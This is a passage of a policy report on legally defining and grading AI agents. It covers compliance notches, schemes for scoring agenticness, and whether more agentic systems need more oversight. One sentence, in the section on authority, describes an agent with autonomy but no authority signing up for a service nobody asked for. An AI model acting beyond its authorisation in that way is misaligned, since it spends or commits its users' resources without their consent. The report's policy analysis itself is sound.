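All three advantages depend on a fact that is easy to establish. The age of majority works because a birth certificate proves age, and age is a reasonable, if rough, guide to maturity. The word "agent" alone provides no such fact, but a legislature could stipulate one without claiming to have found where agency begins. It might define an agent as software in which a model's output can cause an action outside the software with no person confirming it. Version A would not be an agent, because the clerk confirms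 each payment, provided the statute made clear that saving a draft does not count as such an action. B, the scripted version of B, and C would all be agents. The firm could check whether a version met the definition by looking at its own settings.

Such a definition would probably also cover the search chatbot, since a search query goes to an outside service, and it would impose the same duties on B as on C. Whether that matters depends on the duty. Keeping a log is easy for the chatbot's owner, so a legislature could require logs under a broad label and tolerate the mistakes. Requiring a person to approve every action would make the chatbot nearly useless, so the case for a single line is much weaker for that duty.

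## How do developers respond to a single yes-or-no line?

Developers can change a product in response to a legal definition, whereas an age limit works partly because nobody can change their date of birth. If a law defines an agent as software whose model can act without a person's confirmation, the firm behind the invoice assistant can read the definition before it builds version B and decide whether that version will count as an agent.

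### The cliff edge

Suppose assessors can score any product's agenticness from 0 to 1, and a law imposes duties on every product that scores above 0.5. Compliance costs €200,000, however far above 0.5 the product scores. Each 0.1 of agenticness is worth €100,000 to the developer, because customers pay more for software that does more by itself. Every product also has a natural score, which is the score its developer would choose without the law.

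Suppose a product has a natural score of 0.6. Releasing it at that score costs the developer €200,000 in compliance. Cutting it back to 0.5 loses €100,000 of value but avoids the compliance cost, so the developer is €100,000 better off.

| Natural score | Value lost by cutting to 0.5 | Compliance cost saved | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | €50,000 | €200,000 | Cut back, gaining €150,000 |
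| 0.6 | €100,000 | €200,000 | Cut back, gaining €100,000 |
| 0.65 | €150,000 | €200,000 | Cut back, gaining €50,000 |
| 0.7 | €200,000 | €200,000 | Either |
| 0.8 | €300,000 | €200,000 | Keep the product as it is and comply |

Developers gain by cutting a product back to 0.5 as long as the value they lose is less than the cost of the duties. Here the duties cost €200,000 and a full point of agenticness is worth €1,000,000, so developers cut back every product up to 0.2 above the line, meaning those between 0.5 and 0.7. Products therefore cluster at 0.5, with none left just above it. Two products with natural scores of 0.69 and 0.71 are almost the same, but customers get the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.71.

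Economists call this kind of sudden jump in costs a notch, and the British VAT threshold is an example. A survey of compliance costs would miss the €100,000 that the law has cost the developer of the 0.6 product, because that developer spends nothing on compliance. The result might please a regulator that wanted less agentic software, but it would not give a regulator the logs and test results it wanted from products at 0.6.

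The same line also affects large and small developers differently. If a product has so many customers that each 0.1 is worth €1 million, cutting it back is worthwhile only if its natural score is below 0.52. If each 0.1 is worth €20,000, going from 0.5 to 1 earns €100,000 but costs €200,000, so the developer never crosses the line.

### Cutting back, restructuring and leaving

Under the rules in the table, a developer can avoid the duties only by making the product less agentic. For the invoice assistant, that means removing automatic payment from version B, so that the clerk approves every invoice and B becomes the same as version A.

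The firm could instead sell B as two products. One uses the language model to read invoices and save the amounts in a file. The other contains no model and pays every entry below €500 in that file. Neither is an agent if assessed alone, but a customer who installs both has version B. Whether they count as one system depends on how the law defines the system's boundary. Under the Californian proposals, a firm could merge several agents into one to escape the advocacy group's wording, or write the steps into ordinary code to escape Senator Cabaldon's.

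Cheap restructuring is worse for the regulator than cutting back. Suppose splitting a product costs €30,000 in engineering and legal fees. The developer of a product with a natural score of 0.52 does better to cut back, which costs €20,000. Above 0.53, every developer does better to split, including the developer of a 0.9 product who would otherwise have complied. No developer complies, and the most agentic products stay as they were. Enforcement can change this. If the regulator catches one in ten firms that split and fines each €2 million, the expected cost of splitting rises to €230,000, so the developer of the 0.9 product complies and the developer of a 0.6 product cuts back.

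Some products are no longer useful once they are cut back. A customer who has to approve every message that version C sends to a supplier might as well write the messages. If C earns €150,000 in one country and complying with the duties there costs €200,000, the firm will stop selling it there but keep selling it elsewhere. This is likely to happen more often in small jurisdictions than in large ones, because compliance costs about the same in both but small jurisdictions bring in less revenue.

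### How strongly people respond

Income tax provides some of the best evidence on notches. England's higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, but in Pakistan in the late 2000s a higher rate applied to the whole income, so a self-employed person who declared 500,001 rupees instead of 500,000 owed an extra 12,500. Kleven and Waseem (2013) measured how taxpayers responded in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*. The version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* uses all the personal income tax returns filed for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million.

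The two economists counted taxpayers in 500-rupee bands of income and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from each line to estimate how many people would have been near it without the notch. Among the self-employed, the surplus just below a line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number the curve predicted for a single band. Some of these extra taxpayers came from as far as 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above the line. As in the worked example, there was a pile at the line and a thinner range above it.

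But many people still declared incomes just above the line, even though someone who declared between 500,000 and about 514,000 rupees kept less money after tax than someone who declared exactly 500,000. Depending on the line, the number of self-employed people in such a range was 51% to 86% of what the curve predicted. Inattention explains part of this. Between 15% and 30% of the returns in these ranges listed a tax bill that did not match the declared income, compared with 5% to 10% of returns just below the lines.

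Taxpayers responded more as they gained experience. Among self-employed people who filed every year and did not round their income to the nearest thousand, the share with incomes just below a line rose from 25% in 2006 to 32% in 2009. Employees responded much less than the self-employed. Up to 90% of employees in the loss-making ranges stayed there, partly because they had fixed contracts and employers reported most of their wages to the tax office.

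Developers resemble the self-employed more than they resemble employees. They would probably describe their own products to the regulator, and they can choose many features before launch. Many have lawyers who read new rules. But rebuilding a product takes more effort than writing a different number on a tax return, so the Pakistani figures are a poor guide to the size of developers' response.

French employment law shows how a legal threshold can affect the way businesses operate. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern called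 a power law. France had more firms than this pattern predicts just below 50 employees, and fewer at all larger sizes. American data showed no such bulge below 50.

From these gaps they calculated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss came from firms well above the line, because the cost rose with every worker they employed. The €200,000 in the worked example is a fixed sum, so it does not affect a product at 0.9. A duty whose cost grows with use, such as human approval of each payment, would be more like the French rules and affect products far above the line.

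### Real changes and changes on paper

The peak in the number of French firms reporting 49 employees cannot by itself show whether firms stopped hiring. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak appears when employers declare their own size in tax documents, but not under a different measure of size. They conclude that many employers under-report their size because the penalties are weak and a lower number can exempt them from the labour rules. Comparisons of firms on either side of the threshold suggest that it may have only limited effects on their performance or growth.

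If they are right, the 3.4% figure is probably too high, since it treats firms that misreported as firms that stayed small. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, from the French institute IPP, urges caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance and calls for more direct checks on firms. Garicano and his co-authors tested whether evasion changed their results and report that it did not. Other economists disagree with them for reasons unrelated to misreporting. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys also fitted a model to the break in the size distribution, and estimated a one-off cost of about one employee's annual salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%. In their model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3%.

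The Pakistani tax system also had a line that depended on classification, which makes it a closer parallel to a binary label. If self-employment supplied at least half of someone's income, the higher self-employed rates applied to all of it. Below half, the person counted as a wage earner. Among people with both kinds of income, the difference in tax averaged six percentage points. Many reported a self-employment share just under half, and Waseem estimates that the most responsive had lowered their share by 37 percentage points. The tax records do not show whether they did less self-employed work or reported some of that income as wages.

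New York City already applies a yes-or-no line to hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. They must commission a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary on their website and notify candidates (DLA Piper, 2026). Whether a tool is covered depends partly on how the employer uses it, so two employers could use the same model and only one would have to audit it. Software that scores applicants is covered if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion.

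For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see any notices that employers may have given only to people who applied.

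The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a report might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might have done an audit and kept it private. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the firms that comply but not the firms that fail to. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, an example of leaving the market in response to the law.

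The 23 answers could reflect honest reading, relabelling or a mixture of the two. Employers had a strong reason to read the definition narrowly, because although the law does not forbid biased tools, a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the threshold below which a ratio usually attracts suspicion in American employment law. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients were deterred more by what the audit might reveal than by its price.

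The problem seems to have persisted. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audits they knew of up to early November 2024, 44 in total. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a secondary source, describes a 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among 32 companies. The city agency had flagged one problem in the same group.

A legal definition of "agent" could have the same weakness if it depends on facts that only the firm knows, such as how closely a clerk looks at a payment before approving it. There is no direct evidence of how companies respond to an agent definition, because that would need a binding law that attaches their duties to the label, and the Chinese and American definitions are still only in guidance and bills. Any forecast therefore extrapolates from evidence about tax, firm size and hiring software.

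### Calling ordinary software an agent

As long as the word "agent" carries few duties, companies have reasons to use it broadly, as Microsoft does for its invoice product and for software that only answers prompts. Critics call this "agent washing", after greenwashing. Product names alone cannot show how common it is, because sellers who define "agent" broadly may sincerely believe their software qualifies.

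The same firm can both over-claim and avoid the label. Its website can advertise an autonomous agent while its lawyers tell the regulator that the product is a workflow with a human in charge. *Null Compliance* reports a milder case in New York, where one employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

A legislature could discourage this by presuming that anything a company sells as an agent is one, and leaving the company to prove otherwise. Sellers would then have to give up either the word "agent" or the exemption. The presumption would also cover simple chatbots whose makers had merely followed Microsoft's usage, and it would not cover highly agentic products sold under another name. It would work better alongside a test of what the software does than in place of one.

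If the label has value, some firms will seek it out. Suppose that registering as an agent costs €5,000 and brings in €20,000 of extra sales because customers take it as a sign of quality. The developer of a product with a score of 0.2 would gain by registering it, and unless the regulator checked, the register would fill with ordinary software. *Null Compliance* describes similar incentives in other fields, where firms follow rules that may not apply to them, either out of caution or to improve their reputation, and auditors sell services to companies that do not need them. The right of access in the federal AI AGENT Act would be a more concrete reward.

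### When the duties are cheap

Supporters of binary labels can answer much of this by making the duties cheap. If crossing 0.5 costs €5,000, dividing that by €1,000,000 gives 0.005, so only products between 0.5 and 0.505 are worth cutting back. Restructuring for €30,000 would cost more than the duties, so developers would register almost every product above the line.

The position of the line matters less than the cost of the duties it triggers. A line at 0.1 with duties costing €200,000 would still lead developers to cut back every product between 0.1 and 0.3. A low line does add clarity, because most products that anyone would call agents are far above it and few firms can plausibly argue that theirs are below.

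Some evidence supports this answer. Pakistani employees whose wages passed 500,000 rupees had to file their own tax return as well as pay a higher rate. According to Waseem, an earlier version of the study used a 2008 reform to separate the two effects and found that the effect of the filing duty alone was small and statistically insignificant. However, employees were the least responsive group overall, so developers might react more. The theory in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* also supports the answer, since people who face adjustment costs or aren't paying attention will accept small losses rather than change their behavior.

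*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds in South African tax records that people and firms appear to treat the point where they first owe tax as if their bill jumped there, although it rises gradually from zero. If developers react the same way to going from no duties to some, they may avoid crossing a line even when doing so would add very little burden.

Developers may also have good reasons to avoid the "agent" label. Registration is cheap today, but a later legislature can add duties for registered firms, much as California has reused its general definition of AI. Logs cost little to store but can make a lawsuit more expensive. A legislature could reduce these fears by limiting how regulators and courts may use what firms submit, but this would remove some of the benefit of collecting the information.

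Registration, logging and incident reporting could be cheap enough for this answer to work, but thorough testing would probably be too expensive. If the law defines an agent as software that acts without a person's confirmation, and then requires a person to confirm every action, any agent that complies is no longer an agent under the law. The clerk would have to confirm all of version B's payments, so the rule would in effect ban the product it was meant to regulate.

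## What are the dimensions of agenticness, and how are they graded?

The main published schemes grade several dimensions of agenticness separately, rather than giving each product one score between 0 and 1 as the example of the €200,000 duty assumed. The schemes differ in which dimensions they include and sometimes use the same word for different things, so a legislature that wanted a graded scheme could not simply refer to "the dimensions of agenticness".

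### Four dimensions without a scale

Chan and colleagues define their four dimensions as follows:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide, without a concrete specification of how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
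- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions a long way ahead.

The list draws on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. A landlord who hires a letting agent sets a goal (find a tenant) but not a method, and the agent deals with applicants directly, perhaps for months. In the literature-review example, a user who gives the system only a topic also leaves the method to it. Chan and colleagues add that this user may not be able to say which papers are relevant, so greater agency can save the user work but also reduce their control.

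They provide no levels for any dimension, so scoring a real product takes judgment. The table gives one plausible scoring of the invoice assistant, assuming the firm wrote versions A and B as fixed sequences of steps.

| Dimension | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the firm fixed the steps | Low: the same steps plus a payment rule | High: it chooses how to argue a dispute and which terms to offer |
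| Directness of impact | Low: a clerk sends every payment | High under €500, low for larger invoices | High: nobody checks its payments or messages |
| Goal-directedness | Low: each draft follows from the invoice | Low, as for A | High: it keeps seeking better terms after a refusal |
| Long-term planning | Low: one invoice at a time | Low, as for A | High: weeks of linked messages |

Version B differs from A only in directness, and only for small invoices, but that difference lets it pay out €40,000 in a day. A rule that graded only long-term planning would therefore treat A and B alike. Version C differs from A on all four dimensions.

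The goal-directedness scores are the easiest to dispute. An assessor could argue that A acts exactly as if trained to maximise the share of correct drafts, which is a quantifiable objective, and score it high. Under the definition of long-term planning, making long-range predictions is enough, so a climate model that forecasts a century ahead would score high even though it makes no decisions.

### Autonomy is narrower than agenticness

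Many laws and policies, including the EU's AI Act, refer to autonomy, which is a different property from agenticness. Chan and colleagues take their definition of autonomy from robotics, where it means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. In their framework, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps a little with the other three dimensions.

Their factory robot is meant to show the difference between autonomy and agency, since in their view it is autonomous but has no agency. They point to its confinement to the factory, but none of their four definitions covers how far a system's effects spread. The robot would also score high on directness, because nobody approves each weld. Underspecification explains the example better, since engineers usually program such a robot's movements in detail.

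*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody supervising it. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore use "agency" to mean roughly what a system is able to do, while Chan and colleagues use it to cover all four of their dimensions, including the absence of a human in the loop.

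A law that graded duties by autonomy alone would put the calculator in a high tier, and could put an assistant with access to a company's bank account in a low tier if the assistant asked for permission before each step.

Research papers sometimes have good reasons to use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does so because its experiments vary only autonomy and keep the other components of agency constant. Real products vary in all of these components at once. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) bases autonomy levels on the complexity of the tasks an agent handles, measured mainly by the number of steps, which is closer to a planning horizon than to freedom from human involvement.

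Authority is a further property that neither word covers. Bent quotes a nonprofit group's term "agentiality", the degree to which a system "is actually authorized to ably represent the end user". The federal AI AGENT Act's test of express authorization is a yes-or-no version of agentiality. An agent can have a lot of autonomy and no authority, as when it signs up for a service nobody asked for.

### OpenAI's four components and Bent's five dimensions

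Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI divide agenticness into four components and illustrate each with a comparison. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming ranks higher than one that only labels texts as one or the other. Environmental complexity covers the circumstances in which the system can succeed, including how many domains, tools and people are involved and for how long. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks higher than a chess program. Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. Human customer-service staff rank higher than scripted software. Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself in some conditions ranks higher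 than one that needs a driver throughout.

Independent execution resembles directness of impact, but it also depends on how reliably the system works. Suppose a version of the invoice assistant pays every invoice and gets one in five wrong. Its directness is as high as version C's because no human checks the payments, but its independent execution is lower because it often fails. If duties rose with independent execution, a firm could have fewer duties because its product was worse.

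Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities. But generality still affects the score, because goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

Bent's scheme applies only to systems that meet its minimum requirements for being an agent. It rates them as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means keeping an up-to-date memory and acting consistently with it over time. Learning is largely missing from the other schemes, but a regulator has reason to care about it because a system that changes after release may no longer behave as it did in testing.

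Autonomy in this scheme depends partly on how a system handles errors. A trading program that stops when it detects a known problem is at the threshold level. A drone that finds its own way around unexpected obstacles is intermediate, and a factory controller that creates a recovery plan for a new combination of breakdowns is advanced.

Bent's examples include two household products:

| Dimension | Personal assistant that books travel and makes calls | Vacuum cleaning robot |
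|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Intermediate | Threshold |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | Threshold |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | Threshold | Its weakest dimension; it cannot improve with experience |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate |

The robot and the assistant get the same score for autonomy, although only the assistant can spend its owner's money. The robot gets its score because it runs for a long time and returns to its charger when the battery is low, while the assistant still needs confirmation for significant decisions. Bent presents the scores as illustrations, not measurements, but the tie follows from the definition of autonomy, which covers how well a system runs unattended and not what it can do while running.

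### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels and profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define the most detailed levels. They grade autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, each from 0 to 5, and adapted the autonomy levels from the scale for self-driving cars. The "principal" in the table is the person or group the system acts for.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
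|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
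| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | Does every human mental task |

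Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect the environment. It combines the size of a system's effect with the kind of environment it operates in. A simulated environment is a closed space, such as a game, that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it handles material objects without a person in between.

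| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rough guide that needs refinement. It has no obvious place for software that sends a bank transfer. The software moves real money with no person in between, but it handles no physical object. Their example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate computer applications, raises the same difficulty. They treat it as acting mainly in a mediated environment and grade it E.3. Version C of the invoice assistant might get E.3 on the same reasoning, or E.4 if assessors treated payments like physical actions.

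The matrix also overlaps with the autonomy scale, so one design change could raise both scores. If the firm removed the clerk from version A, the software would gain autonomy, and it might also leave the mediated environment and gain efficacy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a system's set of four scores its agentic profile. Their four examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; Waymo's vehicles, which drive themselves on public roads; and two chat models that are now old.

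| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo vehicle | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The four systems rank differently on different dimensions. Waymo scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality. Whether Waymo or Claude is more agentic overall would depend on how much weight a rule gave to each dimension. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude but a lower efficacy score, because its moves affect only a game of Go.

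Some scores also depend on this scheme's definitions. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity because it can respond sensibly to many kinds of complicated request, while AlphaGo only tries to win. AlphaGo would probably score higher on Chan and colleagues' long-term planning dimension, because it chooses each move based on earlier moves and possible later ones.

Sources also disagree about whether physical systems belong on the same scale as software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system higher on efficacy if it acts physically. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness does not depend on physical form and that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, though physical consequences can raise the risks. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, excluded physical devices such as autonomous vehicles and drones from their literature review because,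 they say, governing them differs from governing software.

### Five levels by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy, according to what the user does. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across levels. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- At L1 the user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
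- At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both plan and work, perhaps with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
- At L4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it needs something such as a password, reaches a problem it cannot solve, or wants approval for a consequential action.
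- At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

Versions A and B of the invoice assistant are probably both at L4, because in both the agent does the work and a person approves some consequential step. The clerk approves every payment in A but only the larger ones in B. The scale does not distinguish them because it does not grade what happens when nobody is asked for approval.

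Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a separate five-level scale for agency. At L1, a model only reasons and drafts from the text it receives. L2 adds safe local tools, L3 adds read-only access to outside sources, L4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as saving drafts, and L5 adds actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments. Version A is at L4 because it saves drafts, and B and C are at L5. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approves it. A €600 payment is equally hard to recover whether or not the clerk approved it.

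Even schemes that adopt Feng and colleagues' levels describe them differently. At Safin and Balta's L5, the human "monitors and can intervene", which would be more involvement than the original L5 allows. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lets the L5 user only monitor and mentions no off-switch. If a manager at the buying company can redirect version C's negotiations, C is at L5 under Safin and Balta's scheme but not under Feng and colleagues'.

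The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and requires each to reach at least autonomy level A.3 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. It equates A.3 with L2, the collaborator level in another scheme, but A.3 describes a system that does most tasks alone and needs input only on critical decisions, which sounds at least as close to L3 or L4. A statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would therefore have to name the scheme. Adding the letter "A" would not be enough, because *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has its own levels A1 to A5, which grade what an organisation allows an agent to do. At its A4, people no longer supervise the work as it happens and rely on goals and limits they set beforehand.

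The role names can also mislead, because some autonomy scales grade how much of a task the system performs, while others grade the role of the AI or the role of the user. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, grades the AI's role, so its "consultant" is the AI, whereas the "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale is the human.

### Where the lists agree

All five schemes grade how far a system acts without a person, although they define it differently. They agree much less about everything else.

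| What varies | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person | Directness of impact | Independent execution, if reliable | Autonomy | Autonomy, including recovery from errors | Autonomy, by the user's role |
| Goals | Goal-directedness: acting as if built for an objective | Goal complexity: difficulty and range | Goal complexity: structure of the goal | Goal-directed behaviour: planning and adapting goals | Not graded |
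| Missing instructions | Underspecification: no method given | Partly adaptability | Vague goals, only at GC.5 | Partly goal-directed behaviour | Not graded |
| Environment | No separate dimension | Environmental complexity: how demanding it is | Efficacy: how much the system changes it | Environmental interaction: how well the system perceives and acts on it | Agency, defined but not graded |
| Time | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Length of plan, as a rough measure of goal complexity | Temporal coherence: memory and consistency | Not graded |
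| Range of tasks | Not graded | Part of goal complexity | Generality | Not graded | Not graded |
| Learning | Not graded | Partly adaptability | Not graded | Learning and adaptation | Not graded |

The words "goal" and "environment" are the most likely to confuse a drafter. A thermostat could score high on goal-directedness because it pursues its objective consistently, but it would score close to zero on goal complexity because that objective is so simple. A chatbot that advises users in many fields may cope with a complex environment without changing anything in it. "Underspecified" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues mean that nobody has told the system how to reach its goal, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's GC.5 concerns a goal that is itself unclear. Version C is underspecified only in the first sense, because it has a clear goal (better payment terms) but chooses its own method.

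### Model, deployed system or use

The company that could report a score also varies by dimension. Goal complexity and generality depend mostly on the model, so its developer can test them before release, although extra tools and memory may raise them later. These two dimensions do little to distinguish versions A, B and C, which may all run on the same model.

Directness of impact, efficacy and environmental interaction depend on the whole deployed system: the model and its tools, permissions and approval steps. Learning, temporal coherence and planning horizon depend partly on the model and partly on how it is deployed. A model may be good at long plans, but the deployer can end each session after five steps or delete its memory overnight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat profiles as changeable because the same model can have very different profiles with different tools or in different settings.

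Chan and colleagues' definitions mix these perspectives. Underspecification concerns what a system "can" accomplish, directness concerns what its actions do, and long-term planning concerns what its makers designed or trained it for. Version A runs on a model that might be able to handle a whole dispute by itself, but the firm makes it follow a fixed sequence of steps. Its underspecification is low if assessors score the product and high if they score the model, so a rule would have to specify which one to score.

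The levels in Feng and colleagues' scale depend on both a product's design and its use. Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as the developer's decision, but in their L4 example the user chooses beforehand which actions need approval. Suppose the buyer of version B can change the €500 limit. With a limit of zero, the clerk must approve every invoice and B works like A. With a limit of €50,000, B pays nearly every invoice alone. B's seller knows the default limit but may not know what each customer has chosen.

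Staufer and colleagues faced this problem with platforms on which customers build their own agents, and they assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. That approach puts each product in one tier, which a seller can work out before launch. But it would put a buyer who set B's limit to zero in the same tier as one who set it to €50,000.

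## Does a more agentic system need more oversight?

Graded schemes assume that a system with higher scores should face heavier duties. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The more agentic a system is, the less control people have at the moment it acts.
2. Less control at that moment leads to more harm, or to harm that is harder to correct.
3. Oversight should increase with the harm that people can expect.

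If all three are true, version C of the invoice assistant needs more oversight than version A, whoever buys it.

### Control at the moment of action

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk rises with autonomy. It sorts systems into five levels by how much the model decides what the program does. At the first level, the program only prints the model's text, so people control everything. At the second, the model chooses between branches that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a function and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the system alone as being in control.

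On this scale, control falls with each level almost by definition. The same is true of directness of impact and underspecification in Chan and colleagues' list, since a system scores high on them by working without human approval or detailed instructions. But a system can score high on goal-directedness and long-term planning without reducing human control. A chess engine, for example, can look twenty moves ahead while its owner remains free to ignore its suggestions.

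Planning can still weaken control, because someone who sees one step of a long plan may not be able to tell what the step is for. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 confused people. Chan and colleagues cite the move as evidence that a system free to choose its own methods may find solutions that humans would not. A supervisor who had to approve each move might have rejected move 37.

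The premise covers only the moment of action, but people can also exercise control before and after it. The firm can cap version C's payments in advance, and a customer can read its messages and shut it down. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding tool approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the tool more often.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale also largely leaves out human approval. If version C has only two fixed tools, one for payments and one for messages, it is at the fourth level, even though nobody checks its payments. A coding assistant that writes a script and runs it only after a person has read it matches the table's description of the fifth level. Their narrower prose definition of full autonomy would probably exclude the coding assistant, because it covers only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints".

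### Does less control mean more harm?

Mitchell and colleagues derived a list of 14 values from statements about agents in sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then assessed how increasing autonomy affects each one. They judged that risk grows for nine, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they found that more autonomy could bring benefits as well as risks.

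These ratings rest on argument rather than accident counts, so they support a claim about the direction of risk but not its size. Some are better supported than others. The accuracy rating has a clear mechanism, since a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong answer, while an agent's mistake can lead it to choose the wrong tool and base further steps on the result. Mitchell and colleagues also rate the risks of human-like behaviour as growing with autonomy, but they explain only that these risks exist even at the lowest level.

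Mitchell and colleagues argue that full autonomy removes a safeguard. At the first four levels of their scale, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code, so it can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build such agents and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Supporters of full autonomy hope it could help people understand human intelligence or, in the form of artificial general intelligence, solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even general intelligence should remain under some human control.

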